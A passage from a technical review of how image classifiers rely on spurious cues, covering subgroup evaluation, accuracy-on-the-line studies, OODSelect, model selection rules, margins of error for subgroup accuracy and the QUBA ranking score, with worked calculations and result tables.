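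A hypothetical calculation shows how much this can raise a score. Suppose that two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and that 300 patients at hospital A and 20 at hospital B have pneumonia. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every patient at A a higher score than every patient at B. There are 320 × 1,680 = 537,600 pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. The model ranks 300 × 980 = 294,000 of them correctly and ties on 229,600, in which both patients come from the same hospital. Counting each tie as half,

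AUC = (294,000 + 114,800) / 537,600 = 0.76

Within each hospital, the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Reporting the score separately for each hospital would reveal the problem, but using a larger test set from the same two hospitals would not.

Subgroups can also be defined by the finding on the X-ray. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that medical models that process both images and text can fail on a particular finding without this showing in their overall accuracy. Many X-ray collections take their labels from written reports, which can contain errors, so the researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax. They also gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels. Otherwise, the model could appear to treat a group worse just because that group had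 more difficult cases.

### Finding subgroups without labels

All of these comparisons require someone to know the cue and label it, which can be difficult even for a familiar cue such as a chest drain. CheXpert has no drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a classifier on a labelled subset to detect drains. The classifier's AUC was 0.84 on a test set of only 60 images. To reduce errors, the study kept only images with very high or very low drain scores, roughly the top and bottom tenths.

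Approximate subgroup labels may be good enough for group DRO. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as smiling, which produced 64 subgroups instead of four. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the original four was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% with ordinary training.

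Other methods use a classifier's errors to find the rare images. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, sort training images into an "easy" branch if the network labels them correctly and a "hard" branch if it does not. They then train separate parts of the network for each branch and can repeat the division. The idea is that a classifier that relies on the background will be wrong mainly when the background is misleading.

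They calculate how well this should work for two classes. Let ρ be the share of images in which the cue matches the label, and ε the share in which the classifier's answer differs from the one the cue suggests. The share of rare images among the errors is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this share is 72%, although rare images make up only 5% of the training set. If the classifier departs from the cue in 20% of the images (ε = 0.2), the share falls to 17%, so most of the "hard" images are ordinary ones.

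In their experiments, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men, but only 47% of the benign skin lesions without the patch that served as the cue. The approach also needs a network that still makes errors on its training images. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings made almost none, so there would have been little to sort.

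Methods can also perform worse when they use inferred labels. Nadir and colleagues applied last-layer retraining to Waterbirds with predicted background labels and reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 92.9% with the correct labels, although other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

In medicine, developers often divide test images by recorded attributes such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses unrecorded differences in the image signal. Some newer methods instead group images by the features a network computes for them. But training tends to remove variation irrelevant to the label from these features, so they may no longer contain the difference that causes the errors.

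Very small subgroups are a problem for all of these methods. Delzer and Bender tested a tool that groups images by heatmaps of what influenced the classifier and found that it worked poorly when one subgroup was much smaller than the others.

### Larger vision-language models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests whether larger and more accurate vision-language models also do better on their worst subgroup. It covers 194 models that, like CLIP, match images with written descriptions, and it uses two datasets, CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars contains composite images, and the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each image has two cues, the background and an extra object such as a traffic light or a cow, which combine with the two car types to make eight subgroups.

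The table shows rank correlations across the models:

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy was a fairly good guide to worst-group accuracy on CelebA but a poor one on UrbanCars. Four models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy illustrate the difference:

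| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-SO400M | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| CLIP ViT-H, DFN-5B data | 83.4% | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L | 83.2% | 85.5% | 38.4% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG, MetaCLIP2 data | 83.0% | 86.0% | 31.2% |

On CelebA the four are within 4 points of each other, but on UrbanCars they differ by as much as 55 points.

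Increasing model size alone did not improve worst-group accuracy. Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons between models that differed in size but had the same family, training data and image format. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On average, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

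The average loss on UrbanCars is uncertain, and the individual results vary widely. The larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Among the SigLIP2 models for images 256 pixels wide, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% for the smallest model to 34.4% for the middle one, then rose to 50.4% for the largest. The evidence that size brings no reliable benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

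The wording of the descriptions may also affect these scores. For UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues described city cars as "compact", "sports" or "sedan" and country cars as "truck", "jeep" or "pickup". A model that generally favours one set of words will do badly on the other type of car, even if it does not use the background. A broader set of sentence templates raised the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak.

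Results for separate subgroups suggest that larger models make better use of context. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when both cues matched the car, but only at 0.16 when both were misleading. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy at 0.53 and 0.54, respectively, so models trained on more data tended to do better in both cases.

Data quality may matter too. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about two billion images, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars subgroup, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to filtering alone, but DFNDR-2B comes from the same project as the MobileCLIP2 models, so their design could also have contributed.

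## Evidence that accuracy does predict performance elsewhere

Most of the tests above use images that researchers altered, sorted or selected to expose a particular cue. On new images gathered without that purpose, a classifier's accuracy on its own test set often predicts its performance very well. If this were always true, two classifiers with equal test accuracy would perform equally well elsewhere, and a difference in their core accuracy would matter little in practice.

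### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on data from five sources. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from the source it was trained on and on images from a different source. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the labels of the most similar training images, to convolutional networks and transformers.

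The researchers put both accuracies on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the region near 100%, where each further percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining errors. On this scale, the results for many pairs of datasets lay close to a straight line:

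probit(accuracy on new data) = a × probit(accuracy on test set) + b

The table shows R², the share of the variation in the results on new data that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a similar repeat | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
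| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects | The same objects in other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models were usually less accurate on the new data, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it fewer training images moved it along the line. For the satellite images, the score on new data was each model's accuracy in its worst region of the world, so the trend can also hold for a kind of worst-group accuracy.

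The trend can also hold for part of a test set. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy on all of ImageNet closely predicted accuracy on the dog classes of ImageNet-V2, even though classifiers with equal overall accuracy could have differed widely on dogs.

Developers can look for the trend without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often two networks give the same answer. Where accuracy closely followed a line, agreement followed almost the same line, and where accuracy was irregular, agreement was too.

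These results support an argument against giving much weight to core accuracy:

1. A difference in core accuracy matters in practice only if it changes how many new images a classifier labels correctly.
2. Classifiers with equal accuracy on the test set have nearly equal accuracy on new images.
3. A difference in core accuracy between two such classifiers therefore matters little in practice.

Hesse and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to have higher object focus. This fits the argument, since it suggests that improving accuracy often reduces the harm from unusual backgrounds too. The premise about practical importance is too narrow, because it also matters which images a classifier gets wrong, such as those showing untreated collapsed lungs. But the argument depends mainly on the claim that equally accurate classifiers remain equally accurate on new images.

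### Exceptions to the line

The fit was weakest for wildlife photographs from new cameras, which differ in angle, lighting and background. Of the changes in the table, this one most resembles taking an animal out of its usual surroundings. The results were even less regular when the same photographs were divided differently into training and test sets.

Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on artificially damaged images well for some kinds of damage and poorly for others. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, R² was 0.99 when the researchers added fog to the test images but only 0.44 when they added normally distributed noise. Core accuracy is measured with this kind of noise, so large differences in core accuracy between equally accurate models may partly reflect how the models handle noise, which ordinary accuracy predicts poorly.

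The most serious exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, which models classify by whether they contain tumour tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals used in training, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained large after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each model, so random seeds do not explain it.

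A simple mathematical model helps to explain both the line and its exceptions. Miller and colleagues represent two classes as round clouds of points, which a linear classifier separates. In the new data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α and their width σ by a factor γ. The clouds also move a distance β in opposite directions along a random line. If z is the probit of a classifier's accuracy, then

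z(new) = (α / γ) × z(old) + (β / (γσ)) × cos(angle)

where the angle is between the classifier's weights and the direction of the movement. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the weights, so the last term is close to zero. Two classifiers that tie on the old data then also tie on the new data.

The result changes if the movement follows a feature that only one of the classifiers uses. Suppose that α, γ and σ are 1, β is 2, and both classifiers start at z = 2, or 97.7% accuracy. If the cosine is 0 for the classifier that doesn't use the feature and −0.5 for the one that does, the first stays at 97.7%, while the second falls to z = 1, or 84.1% accuracy. A change in the usual background could have this effect, because classifiers trained on images with that background can learn to use it.

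### When higher accuracy goes with worse performance elsewhere

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined the tissue images more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, longer retraining raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

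The differences at the familiar hospitals were small, so the researchers trained another 24,000 last layers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. Among these, accuracy at the new hospital often rose with accuracy at the familiar hospitals up to a point, then fell.

According to Teney and colleagues, earlier studies missed such patterns because they sampled too few kinds of model. Those studies mainly varied the architecture, but different architectures can learn similar rules when trained the same way. Many also trained every model for a fixed time or kept only the version with the highest test accuracy. Both practices leave out models that have lower test accuracy but perform better elsewhere.

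The researchers showed this with their own results by plotting only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together. The inverse pattern disappeared, and the points formed a nearly vertical line, with similar accuracy at the familiar hospitals but very different accuracy at the new one. This line is more relevant than the inverse pattern when choosing between equally accurate classifiers.

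They also found inverse relations in four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, where they measured performance elsewhere by worst-group accuracy, and another was a collection of scientific abstracts sorted by subject. These experiments used standard training methods, so the pattern does not depend on the unusual penalty. But they say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

They suggest that the size of the change in the data determines how well accuracy predicts performance. Accuracy predicts performance well after a small change, such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. A larger change can separate models that had tied, and a still larger one can reverse the ranking of models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, similarly argue that in many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy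 on the original images also do better on the new ones because the new images do not change the cues that would mislead a classifier.

### Curved relations between subgroups

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets. About 90% of the training images came from a common subgroup and 10% from a rare one, while the new test set had equal numbers of both. In three datasets, including Waterbirds, a spurious feature was associated with the label. In the other three, some images were simply rare.

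Accuracy on the rare subgroup rose linearly with accuracy on the common subgroup, on a probit scale, when there was no spurious feature. With a spurious feature, the relation was curved even on that scale, and over part of the range, models that did better on the common subgroup did worse on the rare one.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers varied only how strongly the spurious feature was associated with the label, keeping the number of images in each class and each subgroup fixed. A stronger association produced a more pronounced curve.

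These results do not show that equally accurate models differ on the rare subgroup. The models lay close to a single curve relating accuracy on the common subgroup to accuracy on the rare one. If the common subgroup makes up 90% of the data and the rare one 10%, a model that leads by one point on the common subgroup must trail by nine on the rare one to tie on average. Unless the curve falls that steeply, each average accuracy corresponds to one place on it, so models that tie on average also nearly tie on the rare subgroup. Changing the training objective can still separate them, as group DRO did on Waterbirds.

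Spurious features also make it harder to predict performance without labels. Networks that use the same misleading cue make the same errors, so they agree more often than would be expected from their accuracy. Liang and colleagues found that performance estimates based on agreement were too high in such cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods for predicting performance on new data fail when strong spurious correlations define the subgroups. In the same benchmark, five of the methods worked much better when the subgroups were based on object category, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

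### Wrong labels in the training data

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong training labels can also reverse the relation. In one experiment, they trained more than 400 networks with different settings on satellite images. The label was associated with the region of the world, and they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5.

Among networks that fitted every noisy training label, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on the new data. Without label noise, those with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on the new data. This positive relation also held, though more weakly, among networks that did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. The spurious association alone was therefore not enough to reverse the trend.

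To reproduce a wrong label, a network has to use details of the image that have nothing to do with the class. Each detail may do little harm on familiar data, but a change in many of them at once can overwhelm the useful features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose that a classifier uses k irrelevant features with weights between τ and M in size, and that the new data shift these features against the correct answer by a weighted average of at least γ. Let σ measure the random variation in the shift and C the classifier's highest score on the original data. If kτγ is at least C, the probability that the shift turns a correct positive answer into an error is at least

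1 − exp(−(kτγ − C)² / (2kσ²M²))

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, this lower limit is 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. Collecting more data may not help, because a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them for the classifier to memorise. In the researchers' simulations with label noise, more data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on new data.

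This is unlikely to be a major problem for ImageNet, whose labels are mostly accurate, but it may matter for chest X-ray datasets labeled from written reports.

### How OODSelect finds reversals inside a positive trend

Models with higher test accuracy can do worse on some images even when they do better on a dataset as a whole. Kaplun and colleagues selected 1,000 images from CINIC-10 on which accuracy fell by nearly 20% when accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 20%.

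In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for much larger sets with a method called OODSelect. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training source. They also recorded which of the new images each model labelled correctly.

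OODSelect then looks for a subset of a chosen size S on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with test accuracy, with both on the probit scale. Checking every subset would take far too long, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets its strength.

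The researchers used 60% of the models to select the images and 20% to choose the best selection. They calculated the final correlations from the remaining 20%, which they had not used in the search.

They applied the method to seven sets of new data. The models learned from four collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, and the new images came from a fifth. The tissue images came from two new hospitals, which the researchers treated as separate sets. VLCS consists of everyday photographs from four collections. PACS consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the sketches were the new data. The wildlife photographs are those of Beery and colleagues. One dataset contains online comments, which the models classified as toxic or not.

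The table shows the largest subset for which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the correlation on a subset of the same size, made up of the images that models most often mislabelled.

| New data | Correlation, all data | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset | Correlation on hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
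| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Tissue, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Wildlife | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
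| PACS | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The chest X-rays give the strongest evidence. Models that did better at the original hospitals also did better on the new X-rays as a whole, but they did worse on a subset of 40,000, or 56% of the new images. On that subset, the correlation was −0.97 and the rank correlation was −0.98.

The evidence is weaker for two of the other datasets, PACS and hospital 5. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. It is positive for both datasets, which suggests that a few extreme models produced the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues state that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, but the sign is different for these two datasets.

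Jarvis's MIT article about the study, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The upper figure roughly matches the largest X-ray subset, but the correlation of −0.46 there allows many exceptions. The claim fits the subset of 40,000 X-rays better.

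### Hard images, wrong labels and selection

OODSelect might simply pick images that are hard for every model. The comparison with the hardest images largely rules this out for the X-rays, the comments and hospital 4, where the correlation on the hardest images is strongly positive. For VLCS and the wildlife photographs, chance could explain the difference between the correlations on the hardest images and those on the selected images.

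Wrong labels are harder to exclude. When a test image has the wrong label, a better classifier is more likely to give the true answer and so be marked wrong. Such images can produce a negative correlation even if they are not among the hardest. Kaplun and colleagues found that wrong or ambiguous labels explain some of the images on which better models do worse, but not all of them. One photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football, which only the more accurate networks recognised.

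Another result is some evidence against wrong labels as the main cause. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models that had not been trained specifically for these tasks. For these models, the two accuracies remained positively correlated on the selected images, at 0.62 or higher in the five image datasets reported. Wrong labels should hurt better models whatever data they learned from, while a cue specific to the original hospitals should mainly hurt models trained on data from those hospitals. The researchers warn against concluding that vision-language models are immune to spurious cues, because both sets of images may have been equally new, or equally familiar, to these models.

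A more basic objection is that a search over so many subsets is bound to find a reversal. Suppose that when test accuracy rises by 10 points, models gain 40 points on a quarter of the new images and lose 2 points on the rest. Average accuracy on the new images rises by 8.5 points. If the search discards the quarter that improved, accuracy on the remaining three quarters has a perfect negative correlation with test accuracy. Correlation depends on how consistent the loss is, not its size, so it is perfect here even though models lose only 2 points.

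Salaudeen and colleagues answer that a large reversed subset need not exist, and in PACS they found only a small one. Randomly chosen subsets kept a positive correlation. The reversals also appeared in models not used in the search and, for the X-rays, when the models used for selection and testing came from different architecture families. Searches for subsets of different sizes turned up many of the same images.

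This answer rules out chance as the main explanation, but not the effect of selecting images by their results. The researchers tested new models on the subsets but did not test new images. A stronger test would define a group in advance by something visible, such as a medical device, and check whether the reversal appears in other patients.

The researchers found only modest differences between the selected X-rays and the full set. For example, 68% of the selected X-rays had a condition in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% overall. The share without any abnormality was almost the same, at 39% and 38%. A hospital therefore could not easily recognise the subset as a distinct group of patients. AI-generated descriptions of the selected images did not solve this problem, and the researchers call them inconsistent.

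### Why a trend does not settle a comparison of two models

Both the positive trends and the reversals describe how performance changes with test accuracy across many models, so a reversal does not by itself show that two equally accurate models differ. On the 40,000 X-rays, where the correlation was −0.97, models with the same test accuracy should perform about equally because they lie close to the same downward-sloping line. Equally accurate models differ more when models typically lie farther from the line.

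R² gives a way to estimate this. Suppose that the probits of the models' accuracies on new data have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are centred on 75% accuracy, so that about two thirds of the models score between 57% and 88%. The difference between two models with the same test accuracy then has a standard deviation, on the probit scale, of

√2 × 0.5 × √(1 − R²)

Near 75% accuracy, one probit unit corresponds to about 31.8 percentage points. The table uses this conversion for several values of R². The actual spread differs between datasets, so its numbers only illustrate the effect.

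| R² | Where it occurs | Typical difference between tied models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.996 | ImageNet-V2 | 1.4 points |
| 0.95 | Lower limit for a strong trend in *Agreement-on-the-Line* | 5.0 points |
| 0.881 | Wildlife, pretrained models | 7.8 points |
| 0.536 | Wildlife, models trained from scratch | 15.3 points |

A high R² also depends on comparing models whose accuracies differ widely. If R² is 0.95 across all the models, and a developer considers only those whose test accuracies span a tenth of the original range on the probit scale, the distances from the line stay the same but the variance along it shrinks to a hundredth, so R² falls to 0.16. Test accuracy can therefore separate good models from poor ones and still be a weak guide for choosing among the best few.

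This may help explain why studies of the tissue images disagree. Salaudeen and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for the two new hospitals, Miller and colleagues found no precise trend, and Teney and colleagues found an inverse one. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 944 models that varied widely in design and training, whereas Teney and colleagues looked for the inverse trend within one network at a time.

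The claim that equally accurate classifiers stay nearly equal therefore holds up well for new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original procedure, so grass probably appears with cows about as often as before, and a classifier that relies on grass loses little accuracy. The claim is much less reliable for new cameras and hospitals. The tissue classifiers had 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals but anywhere from 50% to 95% at a new one. None of these studies measured core accuracy, so it remains unclear whether, of two models with equal test accuracy, the one with higher core accuracy would usually perform better elsewhere.

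## Choosing between models and reporting their quality

Developers usually train many versions of a classifier, with different settings or for different lengths of time. They typically keep the version with the highest average accuracy on validation images, which they leave out of training, and save the test images for a final check. If the validation images come from the same source as the training images, this rule favours versions that use a misleading cue whenever the cue raises accuracy on images from that source, even slightly.

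### How much the selection rule matters

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, examined this for models that learn from several sources of images, called domains, and must then classify images from a new domain. They compared nine training methods on seven datasets, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each, and repeated the whole study three times, which required 45,900 networks. They chose between the settings in three ways:

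- **Training domains:** highest accuracy on validation images from the domains used in training.
- **Omitted domains:** train several models with the same settings, leave out a different domain each time, and take the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains.
- **New domain:** highest accuracy on validation images from the new domain. The researchers do not consider this a valid benchmark, because it requires access to the new domain, but it gives an idea of how much better selection could be.

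The table shows accuracy on the new domain. The wildlife photographs are from Beery and colleagues. The coloured digits are handwritten numerals in two classes, and the link between colour and class varies by domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for learning features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain.

| Selection by accuracy on | Ordinary training, all seven datasets | Ordinary training, wildlife | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
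|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 47.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Omitted domains | 63.8% | 46.2% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| New domain | 68.9% | 52.7% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On the coloured digits, IRM was 11.7 points better than ordinary training when the researchers used images from the new domain to choose the settings. When they used images from the training domains instead, the two methods tied, and both did little better than guessing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

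The coloured digits are an extreme case. Without them, the three averages for ordinary training would be 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. The main exception among the other datasets is the wildlife photographs, where choosing a model by the training domains instead of the new one loses 5.5 points.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy subgroups lose under different rules for deciding when to stop training. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and recorded validation results throughout training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with the best possible stopping point. Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, and worst-class accuracy is the lowest.

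| Dataset | Average accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 30.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 18.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| CXRMultisite (X-rays from two hospitals) | 8.2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Waterbirds | 7.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| NICO++ (objects in six settings) | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| ImageNetBG (random backgrounds) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
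| All 12 datasets | 10.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

None of these rules requires subgroup labels. Yang and colleagues also chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation images with such labels. Choosing by worst-class accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on average, so developers without subgroup labels can still choose much better models than they would by using average accuracy.

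The largest loss, on CheXpert, seems to come mostly from class imbalance. About 90% of the images belong to one class, so a model can reach 90% average accuracy by giving every image the same label, but its worst-class accuracy would be zero. Spurious features have little to do with the loss, because the subgroups in this dataset combine the label with race and gender, which are hardly associated with the label.

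CXRMultisite is a better test of a spurious cue, because 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Choosing models by worst-class accuracy reduced the loss there by only 1.3 points. It worked much better on Waterbirds, probably because the validation set has balanced backgrounds, so half of its waterbirds are on land. If the validation set had the same mix as the training set, only 5% of its waterbirds would be on land, and accuracy on all waterbirds would barely reflect accuracy on those birds.

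Developers often have only a small validation set that is as skewed as the training set. Delzer and Bender tested methods for correcting biased models under these conditions and found that the choice of models and settings was unreliable because there were too few images from rare subgroups.

### Margins of error for subgroups

If a model labels a share a of n randomly drawn images correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately

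margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the margin is 0.35 points for 50,000 images, 1.1 points for 5,000, 3.5 points for 500 and 11 points for 50. A subgroup that makes up 1% of a test set of 5,000 has only 50 images. To measure its accuracy to within 2 points, researchers would need about 1,540 images of that subgroup, or a random sample of about 154,000 images. Collecting the rare images separately is usually cheaper.

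The formula fails for scores near 0% or 100%. It gives a margin of zero for a model that labels all 50 images correctly, although a model with a true accuracy of 94% would get all 50 right about one time in 22.

Two models tested on different sets of 50 images, each with an accuracy of about 80%, would have to differ by about 16 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Testing both on the same images is more precise, because only the images that exactly one of them labels correctly affect the comparison. If d is the share of such images and D the difference in accuracy, then

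margin for the difference = 1.96 × √((d − D²) / n)

With d = 10% and a small difference in accuracy, the margin is about 0.3 points for 50,000 images but 8.8 points for 50.

Worst-group accuracy also tends to underestimate a model's true accuracy on its worst subgroup, because chance pushes some of the measured accuracies down and the lowest is usually one of these. The table shows what to expect from a model with a true accuracy of 80% on every subgroup, measured on 50 test images per subgroup.

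| Number of subgroups | Expected lowest accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 350 | 62% |

A model tested on 350 subgroups could thus seem to have a serious weakness when it has none. NICO++ is close to this case, with about 350 combinations of object and setting and 50 test images for each. Models should not be compared by their lowest subgroup score if they were tested on different numbers of subgroups or on subgroups of different sizes.

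Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing the accuracy and number of images for every subgroup and widening the margins of error to allow for the number of comparisons. For ten subgroups of 50 images each, the margin at 80% accuracy grows from 11 to about 16 points. Researchers can also retest the apparent worst subgroup on new images, which matters most when they found that subgroup by searching through the results, as with OODSelect.

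### What a single score leaves out

Worst-group accuracy does not directly measure false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. Model A is 75% accurate on both diseased and healthy patients, so it raises 75 correct alarms and 225 false ones. Model B detects only 50% of the diseased patients but is 97% accurate on healthy ones, so it raises 50 correct alarms and 27 false ones. Model A has the better worst-class accuracy (75% against 50%), but only 25% of its alarms are correct, compared with 65% for model B. The share of a model's answers for a class that are correct is called its precision for that class. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in the class where it was lowest.

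A benchmark could therefore report average accuracy, accuracy and precision for each subgroup, and a measure of reliance on the object, all with margins of error. Readers may still want a single ranking. Hesse and colleagues offer one for their 326 classifiers, the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy). For each of their nine measures, they calculate how far a model is from the average in standard deviations:

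z(i) = (model's value − average value) / standard deviation

They reverse the sign for calibration error and number of parameters, for which lower is better. To limit the influence of extreme models, they leave out the top and bottom 10% when they calculate the average and the standard deviation. The score is the weighted average

QUBA = (w(1) × z(1) + … + w(9) × z(9)) / (w(1) + … + w(9))

| Measure | Default weight | Share of the score |
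|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, calibration error, class balance, number of parameters | 1 each | 1/6 each |
| Object focus, shape bias | 1/2 each | 1/12 each |
| Resistance to attacks, to image damage and to unfamiliar kinds of image | 1/3 each | 1/18 each |

Object focus, which measures how little accuracy a model loses when image backgrounds change, makes up a twelfth of the score. If two otherwise identical models differ by two standard deviations in object focus, their scores differ by 0.17. If the model with the lower object focus were also one standard deviation smaller, that would make up the difference. This weighting may suit someone who needs a small model, but it makes the score a poor test of whether a model relies on the background.

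Which model comes first also depends on the weights. With the default weights, the transformer EVA02-B leads with 1.08, ahead of Hiera-B-Plus with 1.03. The weights add up to 6, so EVA02-B's weighted total is about 0.3 higher (6 × 0.05). Hiera-B-Plus has better class balance (0.93 against 0.83), meaning that its accuracy and confidence vary less between classes. Doubling the weight of class balance raises its total by 0.10/σ relative to EVA02-B's, where σ is the standard deviation of class balance. Hiera-B-Plus then overtakes EVA02-B if σ is below 0.33, which is almost certain because class balance mostly lies between 0.75 and 0.93. If σ were 0.03, raising the weight from 1 to 1.1 would be enough.

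Hesse and colleagues tested different weights and found that Hiera models came first when class balance counted double. They intend users to adjust the weights to their own needs. The ranking depends much less on which models supply the averages and standard deviations. When the researchers calculated these from random samples of 100 models, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.97.

### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

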